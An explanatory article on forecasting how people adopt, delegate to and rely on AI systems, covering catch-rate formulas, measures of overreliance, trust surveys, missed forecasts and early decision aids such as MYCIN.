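# Forecasting how people will delegate to and rely on AI systems

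## What is being predicted and how it is measured

Forecasting reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating, usually before a system goes into service, how many people will use it, which tasks they will give it, how often they will act on its output and how often they will notice its errors. The subject grew out of human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, which covered pilots and plant operators long before trained models gave advice. Newer experiments test how people make decisions when an AI system gives them a recommendation.

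Developers, regulators and employers want such forecasts because the harm a system does depends on how people use it as well as on its accuracy. A model that suggests the wrong drug dose once in a thousand prescriptions does little damage if a pharmacist checks every dose, but much more if the pharmacist has stopped checking. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference, because its error rate is the same in both pharmacies.

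### Use, misuse and disuse

Adoption is whether, and how often, people or organisations use an AI system. Delegation is narrower and means giving the system a task or decision to carry out, whether or not anyone looks at the result afterwards. Reliance means acting on the system's output, so a person who complains about a tool but does what it recommends is relying on it. Checking is whatever a person does to find out whether the output is right before acting on it or letting it stand. One of these can be common where another is rare. A law firm can buy licences for everyone and find that its lawyers use the software only to tidy their emails, while a programmer may have an AI system write whole changes to a program and still read every line.

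*A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) uses "overreliance" to mean following incorrect advice and "underreliance" to mean failing to follow correct advice. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. It leads to errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, described in *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), looks like an error of omission. The ship's navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

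Much of this vocabulary goes back to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on automation in general. They defined use as operators voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they attributed commonly to false alarms. Abuse is the automation of functions by designers and managers without due regard for the consequences for human performance. Abuse matters to forecasters because operators do not always choose which tasks to hand over.

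Parasuraman and Riley's concept of misuse applies to AI almost unchanged, but their concept of disuse covers two behaviors that need separate numbers in a forecast. One is low adoption, as when an operator never switches an aid on. The other is underreliance, as when an operator reads the aid's correct warning and dismisses it.

### From tasks to errors that get through

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case's oversight assumption, if it has one, is the premise that people will notice and stop a given share of the system's failures.

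A short formula connects the assumption to behaviour:

Errors that get through = N × u × h × e × (1 − c)

Here N is the number of tasks, u the share of them on which people use AI, h the share of those that they hand over to it, and e the AI's error rate on the tasks it receives. The last term, c, is the catch rate: the share of the AI's errors that a person notices and stops. It is itself a product of three chances:

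c = chance that someone reviews × chance that the reviewer notices × chance that the reviewer acts

Suppose an accounts department processes 10,000 invoices a year. Its clerks use an AI system on 60% of them and let it do the whole entry on half of those, or 3,000 invoices. At an error rate of 1%, the system gets 30 wrong. Someone reviews 80% of the entries, spots half the errors in them, and corrects 90% of the errors spotted. The catch rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, and about 19 wrong entries get through.

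Suppose the clerks then get used to the system, hand over 80% of the invoices on which they use it, and review only half of the entries. Nearly twice as many errors now get through, although the model has not changed.

| Situation | h | Chance of review | c | e | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1% | about 19 |
| Once clerks are used to it | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 1% | about 37 |
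| Same habits, better model | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.5% | about 19 |

In the bottom row, the developer halves the error rate, which may be a considerable technical achievement, but the department only ends up back where it started.

Because the three chances multiply, the catch rate can never be higher than the lowest of them. If the clerks spotted every error they looked at, but the rates of review and correction stayed the same, the catch rate would be 0.72 and eight errors would still get through. The error count depends on 1 − c, so a small mistake about a high catch rate throws the forecast off more, in proportion, than the same mistake about a low one. If a forecaster expects reviewers to stop 98% of failures and they stop 96%, twice as many get through as expected. If the forecaster expects 36% and they stop 34%, only about 3% more get through.

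The multiplication also requires each rate to describe the cases left over from the previous step. The error rate must come from the tasks people hand over, which may be harder or easier than those in a benchmark, and the chance of noticing must come from the kinds of errors the system makes. The rates are not independent of each other, either. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people quickly overrelied on highly accurate automation and underrelied on less reliable automation. If that holds for the clerks, lowering e will tend to lower c too, and the bottom row of the table is too optimistic.

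The formula leaves out the effort wasted when people reject correct work. Of the 3,000 entries in the example, 2,970 are correct. If clerks review 80% of the entries and wrongly reject one in fifty of the correct ones they see, they redo nearly 50 correct entries by hand, which is more than the 30 errors the system made.

### Approval rate and catch rate

The hardest term to observe is probably c. A company usually has only a log. Where an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps) asks its user for permission before it acts, the log gives the approval rate, which is the share of all proposed actions, good and bad, that the user accepts. Because this rate counts good and bad actions together, a very high one doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention.

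Approval rate, the share of an AI agent's actions that a reviewer approves, does not by itself measure how well the reviewer oversees the agent. Suppose 5 of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous. A reviewer who rejects only those five has an approval rate of 99.5%, and one who approves everything has a rate of 100%. A reviewer who rejects five harmless actions and approves every dangerous one also has a rate of 99.5%, but a catch rate (the share of dangerous actions rejected) of zero.

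For yes-or-no decisions, where overriding a recommendation means giving the opposite answer, Schoeffer and colleagues worked out the general relation between how often people follow an AI and how accurate their decisions are. If an AI is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person follows 7 of its 10 recommendations, the person's accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. It is 100% if they follow the seven right recommendations, and 40% if they follow all three wrong ones and override three right ones. Someone who cannot tell right from wrong recommendations, and so follows 70% of each, will be correct 58% of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

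They also derive a lower limit on how often a person should follow the AI. If the AI's accuracy is a, a person who follows less than 2a − 100% of its recommendations will do worse than the AI alone. The limit is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time, 80% at 90% accuracy, and 98% at 99% accuracy. People who oversee a highly accurate AI well must therefore approve nearly all of its recommendations.

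An approval rate does support one inference. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that a person who follows more recommendations than the AI gets right must have accepted some wrong ones. In the example with five dangerous actions, an approval rate of 99.8% means at most two rejections, so the person approved at least three dangerous actions. But this inference requires knowing how many actions were dangerous, which an ordinary log does not record.

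The catch rate has to come from somewhere else:

Catch rate = wrong outputs that a person noticed and stopped ÷ all wrong outputs

The numerator, errors caught, is fairly easy to count, but the denominator, total errors, is hard to count because errors that nobody noticed leave no trace until something goes wrong. Investigators usually get around this by planting known errors in the work. If they plant 40 and the reviewers catch 14, the catch rate is 35%. With only 40 errors, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 22% to 50%, which in the invoice example means that between 15 and 23 errors get through. The estimate is even less precise for rare, dangerous errors, because a test that resembles real work will contain very few of them.

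### Measuring how people take advice

Planted errors suit delegated work, where the AI acts and a person reviews the result. Often, though, the AI only advises and the person decides. To study these cases, most experimenters use the judge-advisor system, a design that Eckhardt and colleagues trace to research on advice between humans. The participant gives an initial answer, sees the AI's advice, and gives a final answer. The experimenter then compares the two answers.

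For numerical judgments the standard measure is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If an insurance assessor estimates a repair at £4,000, sees a system's estimate of £8,000, and settles on £5,000, the weight of advice is 1,000 ÷ 4,000 = 0.25. The assessor moved a quarter of the way from their own estimate to the system's. A value of zero means that the person ignored the advice, and one means that they adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the initial estimate and the advice are the same, and erratic when they are close.

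Choices between fixed options need a different approach. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), set out the usual pair of fractions:

Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI ÷ all decisions

Switching rate = decisions changed to match the AI ÷ decisions where person and AI first disagreed

Suppose a participant makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, initially matches the AI on 70, and switches to its answer on 12 of the other 30. The agreement fraction is 82%, which sounds like heavy reliance, but the switching rate is 40% of the initial disagreements, and only 12 decisions visibly changed. The 70 initial matches don't show whether the advice had any effect. *Why not both?* (2023), an experiment on explanations and uncertainty, suggests that the effect may be small in some of these cases. Participants rated their own reliance on the model below 3 on a 7-point scale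 in 29% of the trials where they and the model agreed.

Switching can be wise or foolish, though, and neither fraction distinguishes the two. For that, researchers use a pair of measures:

Relative AI reliance = switches to the right answer ÷ cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong

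These are the rate of taking right advice and the rate of resisting wrong advice. If the AI was right in 20 of the 30 disagreements, two participants who each switched 12 times would have the same switching rate but could score very differently on these measures. One who switched 11 times when the AI was right and once when it was wrong took right advice 55% of the time and resisted wrong advice 90% of the time. One who switched 4 times when the AI was right and 8 times when it was wrong scored 20% on both.

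Results from real data can depend heavily on the choice of measure. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to each rate 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. The doctors rated each image once unaided and once after seeing an AI recommendation, which the researchers had arranged to be wrong for 5 images. On average, the doctors moved their ratings only about a tenth of the way towards the advice, and slightly further when it was right. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

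| First answer | AI advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 |
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 |

The dermatologists took correct AI advice in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%) and resisted wrong advice in 487 of 569 (86%). These figures point to underreliance, which might reassure anyone worried about doctors deferring to AI.

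A catch rate, by contrast, counts every case in which the AI was wrong. The AI gave wrong advice 1,115 times, and the doctors ended with the right answer in 490 of those cases, or 44%. This is lower than the 86% resistance rate because that measure excludes the 546 cases in which the doctor was wrong before the advice arrived and so had no right answer to defend. Only 82 final errors involved a doctor who had started out right. The 44% is best read as a minimum, since Küper and colleagues counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, and an undecided doctor has not fully accepted the AI's mistake. But it is a better guide than 86% to how many errors get through, because a reviewer who makes the same mistake as the AI won't catch it, however independent-minded.

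Researchers have not settled on a definition of overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten counted any wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance, while another ten used the paired measures, which require the person to have begun with the right answer. The dermatologists overrelied in 625 of 1,115 cases (56%) by the broad definition and in 82 of 569 (14%) by the narrow one. Someone studying whether advice changes minds has good reason to prefer the narrow definition, because it excludes people who were already wrong before they saw the advice. A forecaster of harm generally wants the broad one, because the patient is no better off if the doctor made the mistake unaided. An overreliance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cases are in the denominator.

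The paired measures also have a practical weakness because they need an initial answer. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that many real decisions have none, because the recommendation is on the screen from the start. Asking for an initial answer may change behaviour, since people tend to anchor on what they have already said. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis examined nevertheless used this kind of staged design, and 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks outside their expertise. Nearly all the measures also require an answer that is simply right or wrong. A drafted contract or a long piece of generated code can be right in most places and badly wrong in one, and researchers have not yet agreed on what following the advice would mean for such work.

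### Why stated trust is a poor substitute

Asking people how much they trust a system is faster and cheaper than observing what they do, but trust does not always lead to reliance. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on. People may also rely on a system they distrust. Eckhardt and colleagues give the example of a judge who distrusts a program that predicts reoffending but still bases sentences on it, either because there is no alternative or to shift the responsibility.

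How closely trust matches behaviour varies from study to study. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers to a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Among the dermatologists Küper and colleagues studied, trust accounted for 5.8% of the variation in reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the literature on automation in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, however, cites some work that found a strong relationship and some that found trust and behaviour diverged widely.

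The weak link between trust ratings and behaviour doesn't seem steady enough for a forecaster to correct for. Patton and Wickens report that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) found nearly the opposite. Their participants identified colours with an aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants' behaviour followed the aid's reliability, but trust did not differ between the groups at any point.

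People sometimes rely more on the source they trust less. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) described AI systems as shallow, prone to making things up and weak at mathematics, but said they relied on them heavily. They thought better of human experts but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. Interviews are weak evidence of behavior, since the reliance is self-reported too, but the explanation is plausible because embarrassment is unrelated to accuracy and a question about trust will not measure it.

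Trust questionnaires can be useful. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such instruments, describes a three-item scale that responded to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to rely on it, though people may not act on that intention. For a forecaster, the most worrying finding from the dermatologists is that those who trusted the system more followed more of its advice, whether it was right or wrong. A rise in trust could therefore mean better or worse decisions, depending on how often the system is wrong and how good the doctors were without it.

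## Why people's use of AI is harder to predict than what AI can do

A developer can learn a good deal about a finished model before anyone else uses it. Developers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. They can repeat the test a month later and compare the score with those of earlier models. The score gives a rough estimate of e in the formula for errors that get through. The other terms depend on how often clerks decide to use the model (u), how much they hand over to it (h) and how closely they check the results (c). Tests of the model can't measure these decisions because they don't include the clerks.

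The claim that use is harder to predict than capability can be about a particular system or about the future of AI in general. For a particular system, it means that testing before release reveals more about what the system can do than about how people will use it. For AI in general, it means that forecasts of use a year or two ahead will have larger errors than forecasts of benchmark scores. The evidence is much better for the claim about particular systems.

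### People judge AI as they would judge a person

Someone deciding whether to give AI a task has to guess how well it will do, and the obvious guide is experience with other people. A person who can solve hard equations can normally add fractions, but AI systems don't always follow this pattern. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call the expectation that they will "human projection". They tested this expectation against ChatGPT's answers to 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from school tests, measuring each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. It failed about a fifth of the questions whether people found them easy or hard.

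The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 others to predict a randomly chosen person's. People expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions that were harder for humans, although its actual performance hardly varied with human difficulty. Predictions for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as predictions for a person. Participants also saw how ChatGPT or the person had done on one other question and then revised their predictions. They lowered them more after a failure on an easy question than on a hard one, and raised them more after a success on a hard question than on an easy one.

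This is a sensible way to judge people, since failing an easy question is strong evidence of low ability. Dreyfuss and Raux's model assumes that users place an AI system on a single scale of ability, and that they misjudge which tasks are difficult for it:

Perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. At 0, the user judges the AI without reference to what people find hard, and at 1, the user assumes that whatever is hard for people is hard for the AI.

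In the model, experience doesn't correct the mistake. A user who sees AI beat people at hard tasks concludes that it has more ability. Because the user judges ability on a single scale, they expect AI to do better at everything and hand over the easy tasks too, including those that people do better. If the user instead concludes that people have more ability, they keep every task, even those that AI does better. Handing over only the hard tasks or only the easy ones is never a stable outcome in the model, even when it would give the best results.

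In one experiment, 117 participants chose between a human and an AI system for each of 60 mathematics tasks and saw the result after every choice. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard tasks, while the human succeeded 78% of the time on easy tasks and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the hard tasks. When the AI had a name and a conversational manner, 55% of participants chose this policy and 34% ended up giving the AI every task, compared with 73% and 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box.

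Giving every task to the AI lowered expected success only slightly in this experiment. Over ten easy and ten hard tasks, a participant who did so could expect 13.2 successes, compared with 14.4 under the best policy and 10.1 without the AI. Participants also had only thirty easy tasks in which to notice a gap of 12 percentage points. The result therefore doesn't establish that people would persist in a mistake that lowered their success much more. But noisy feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the black-box group had equally noisy feedback and did better.

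If the model is right, a steady improvement in capability can produce a jump in delegation. Dreyfuss and Raux show that when the technology improves over time, projection first delays adoption and then leads people to delegate too much. Someone who extrapolated from the period of slow adoption would not predict the jump.

People can also respond differently to two systems with the same error rate. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents and expectant parents real answers that a benchmark would have marked wrong and that other people had rated as equally useless. Some were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others were stranger, such as answering the same question with advice about baby food. Among participants who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the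 chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones. Few people in either group went on to use the chatbot (1.3% against 3.3%, or roughly 6 people against 15), so the effect on lasting use is uncertain.

### Experience, workplace rules and defaults

A good forecast of how people use a system in its first week may be wrong by the sixth month. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers about the main tasks in their jobs and asked which of those tasks they regularly used generative AI for. Experienced users used it for more tasks. Workers whose jobs included tasks where AI use is common were also more likely to use it for their other tasks. The researchers suggest that learning to use AI takes a one-off effort, which a worker makes for one clear benefit before trying the tool elsewhere. If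 so, a trial with new users will understate how much work they eventually hand over. It may also overstate how carefully they will check the output once they are used to the system, as with the invoice clerks.

The survey also shows that the task itself does little to determine whether people use AI. For most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do them use AI, and the share never exceeds 70%. People who do very similar work, with much the same models available, differ in whether they use AI, and testing the models can't show which people will.

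A more direct check uses exposure scores, which estimate how far AI could affect each occupation or task. Bick and colleagues compared several of these with actual use. The best score accounted for 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, and the worst for 5%. Across tasks, the range was 7% to 44%. Three of the four sets of scores they cite date from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so the lowest figures may partly reflect an older idea of what AI would be good at.

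Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than their exposure scores implied. Bick and colleagues suggest that compliance rules, data privacy and limited technical skills hold these workers back, and that liability may do the same in work involving care or safety. Workers with more autonomy tended to use AI more than their scores implied, perhaps because they don't need permission and have more to gain from producing more. How workers are paid could also matter. A freelancer who charges a fixed price keeps the time that AI saves, while a clerk on an hourly wage may just get more invoices to process. The survey doesn't test these explanations, but they all concern features of the job that a better model wouldn't change.

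A supplier can also change how people use an AI system without changing the model. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* describes an experiment where people looked for answers on British government web pages. When a chatbot took up the whole page, 53% of participants sent it a message. When it was in a small box in the corner, 31% did in one version and 26% in another. In a pilot study in hospital emergency departments, prompts that included comparisons with colleagues raised use of an AI decision tool from 21% to 39%. In the formula, doubling u doubles the errors that get through if everything else stays the same, so a layout change that doubled u could do as much damage as doubling the model's error rate. Suppliers can make such changes overnight and for every customer at once, as one did when it changed the default setting of a coding agent in 2026.

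### Forecasts that change behaviour, and records that stay private

People can change their behaviour in response to a forecast about it. If a developer announces that reviewers will probably miss half of an agent's dangerous actions, some customers will add a second reviewer, which will make the forecast wrong. A forecast of wide adoption may instead help bring it about. The Behavioural Insights Team cites a study in which people were far more willing to use an algorithm for predicting share prices after learning that most other users did. It is unclear how large these effects are for published forecasts about AI. Capability forecasts can also influence results to some extent, since laboratories train models with popular benchmarks in mind, but publishing a predicted score doesn't change what a finished model will score.

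Forecasters of use also have poorer data. Anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark on it, but records of what people ask it and what they do with the answers usually belong to the supplier or the employer. The summaries that companies publish are hard to reconcile. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with figures from chats with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and found that no two of the four sources correlated above 0.4 on which tasks people use AI for. One reason is that the software that sorts the chats usually has no information about the user's job. It classified more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written material, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers, though many of those users were probably preparing a report or a legal document. Chat logs also omit people who don't use AI and what users did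 after closing the window.

Even the starting point for a forecast depends on which measure of AI use is being forecast. TechInformed summarised a Federal Reserve note that compared three American surveys from around the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be true, but a forecaster who chooses the wrong one as a baseline will start out wrong by a factor of about two or more.

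### The radiologist forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, though it might take ten. The ten years ended in 2026, and hospitals still employ radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the forecast as missed.

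Hinton's remark combined a prediction about what AI could do with a conclusion about what hospitals would need. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, though later than he predicted. But his conclusion didn't follow, because a forecaster could be right about the software and still badly wrong about how many radiologists hospitals would want. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 study in which radiologists given high-quality AI predictions did not diagnose more accurately, because they gave the predictions the wrong weight. Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job, and someone has to take responsibility for the report.

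That is only one case, however, and it is famous because it failed. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026. The only one that came true was about capability: AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four failures were largely about use: radiologists becoming obsolete, AI writing 90% of code, and AI agents joining the workforce. The fourth, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, was about capability. These results fit the claim that use is harder to predict than capability, but the site selects highly publicized predictions, which tend to overestimate how much will happen and how soon.

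### Forecasts of capability have missed too

A fairer test is to ask the same people about both. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The last column below shows the change the median forecaster expected as a percentage of the actual change, so 100% would be a perfect forecast.

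| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Result | Expected change ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
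| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 886% |

The two social quantities have the worst results in the table, which supports the claim. The figure for public concern overstates the error, because concern barely moved and the forecast was only about 1.4 percentage points too high. The survey also gave revenue forecasters an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure was about $6.4bn, but even tripling that would have given only $19bn. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also forecast much too little revenue, but was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks.

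Capability forecasts look much worse over a longer period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September 2026. The median forecast for 2025 on the same benchmark was almost exactly right, so accurate forecasts for one year were weak evidence that later ones would be accurate.

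In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a similar miss in programming. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard coding problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but a model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

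Some predictions about use were more accurate than these. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Most also correctly predicted that AI would have had little effect on GDP or employment so far. But revenue again grew faster than expected. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90bn a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed that by July.

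Todd's evidence shows that AI capability can be hard to predict too, because forecasters have to choose the right trend to extrapolate. In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He placed many of his forecasts between the old trend and the new one, and ended up too low.

The missed revenue forecasts are weaker evidence about use than they appear. Forecasters who underestimate how fast models will improve will also underestimate how fast revenue will grow, so part of the revenue error probably comes from the capability error. Revenue is also an imperfect proxy for adoption. It rises when existing customers run more agents or pay for more expensive models, even if nobody new starts using AI, and it doesn't measure whether customers check the output.

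### Fast uptake and slow change

People who agree about what AI can do still disagree about how quickly it will change ordinary work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the economic effects of AI will take decades to arrive, as those of electricity did, because organisations and laws change slowly even when inventions come quickly. They think adoption is particularly slow where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, rapid progress on benchmarks is a poor predictor of how people will use AI.

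The number of users has grown very fast, though. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 45% of working-age Americans used generative AI by late 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's launch. The figure was 60.8% by August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, and use at work had reached about 44% in a third of the time that personal computers took. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this comparison because computers were expensive to buy and because the comparison ignores how many hours people spend on each technology.

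By one tracker's estimate, American workers spent 5.3% of their working time using generative AI in August 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that adoption is growing rapidly among firms and consumers. However, most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and its effects on jobs and productivity have been small so far. Adoption can grow quickly while work changes slowly if many people try AI but few reorganise their work around it.

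The share of work done with AI matters more for forecasting harm than the number of people who have tried it, but the average share is of limited use for a particular workplace. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026) shows that in life, physical and social science occupations, AI assisted 3.2% of working hours in the third quarter of 2025, 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 10.1% in the second. Some of this movement is probably noise from a small sample, but a forecaster working on laboratory software would have to decide how much.

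### Totals and rare moments

Total adoption may be fairly easy to predict, because millions of separate choices average out. Use outside work has grown particularly smoothly. In FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (2026), it rises every quarter, from 45.9% of working-age Americans in the second quarter of 2025 to 54.8% a year later.

Use of AI at work follows a less regular trend. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reported that the share of workers using generative AI at work rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of about 47.5% for August, but the survey's figure was 40.5%. With roughly 3,500 workers in each wave, sampling error in a simple random sample would rarely change the result by more than about 2.3 points between waves. An online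 panel has other sources of error, so the fall may not be real, but the forecast would still have missed the survey's figure by seven points.

If a forecaster overestimated u by the same proportion as that miss, however, the predicted number of errors getting through would be only about 17% too high. Even a small mistake about a high catch rate can change the prediction far more. The catch rate for rare, dangerous actions also has the least data behind it. If an organisation knows of five such actions and its reviewers stopped four, the observed catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99%.

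Capability is also hard to forecast when the event in question is rare. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and it did. But once a model exists, its developer can run it on the same dangerous case ten thousand times, starting from the same state each time. Nobody can test a human reviewer this way, because what reviewers have just seen may change how carefully they check the next action. They may look harder after finding a planted error, or not look at all after approving three hundred harmless actions in one afternoon.

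## How earlier decision aids were adopted, ignored and overused

Forecasters can base their first estimate of how people will treat a new AI system on how doctors, judges and managers treated earlier decision aids. They call a set of similar past cases like these a reference class. If doctors dismissed nine in ten warnings from older prescribing software, nine in ten is a sensible first guess for a new warning system. The forecaster then adjusts that guess for differences between the new case and the earlier ones.

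The past cases differ greatly, though. Some accurate aids went almost unused, while American clinics spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on one that didn't help them find more cancers. A starting estimate is only useful if the forecaster can tell which of these cases a new system is likely to resemble.

### Accurate aids that hardly anyone used

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing clinicians' predictions about people with those of statistical formulas, which combine a fixed set of facts in the same way every time. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a later preface in which Meehl cites 136 studies from many fields. Clinicians' informal judgment beat the formula in no more than 5% of them, though the rest include ties. Formulas do better at some tasks than others. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic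 Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing disease were rarely better than doctors' own judgment, and that missing fewer cases generally meant wrongly flagging more healthy people.

These comparisons test a formula against a person, but forecasting reliance requires knowing what people do when they can see the formula's answer and are free to ignore it. Formulas didn't replace the clinicians. Seventy years after Meehl's book, loan officers, therapists and judges still normally made the final decision, even where an algorithm predicted the outcome, according to Albright (2024) in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

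MYCIN is the best-known example of an accurate aid that went unused. Researchers at Stanford University built the program in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Eight outside specialists rated prescriptions from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, two less senior doctors and a medical student, along with the treatment each patient had actually received. The raters did not know who had written each prescription or that a computer had taken part. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the Stanford specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, so it was probably only about as good as the specialists.

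Expectations for medical AI were high. Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN could be valuable to doctors with little experience of the infections it covered, though they noted that nobody yet knew whether doctors would accept it. Scientific American later recalled heavy media coverage in the 1970s and 1980s that put medical AI on the covers of newsweeklies.

Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. Its builders explained why in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, often by copying out laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. A consultation could take half an hour or even an hour. Most doctors also seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, despite evidence that they often chose badly.

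MYCIN was accurate, but its builders expected doctors to reject it and never ran the trial that would have shown whether they did. They also admitted that two key colleagues were leaving, money was hard to find and they had lost interest in the project. MYCIN is therefore better evidence of how an aid can fail to reach its users than of how users behave once they have it.

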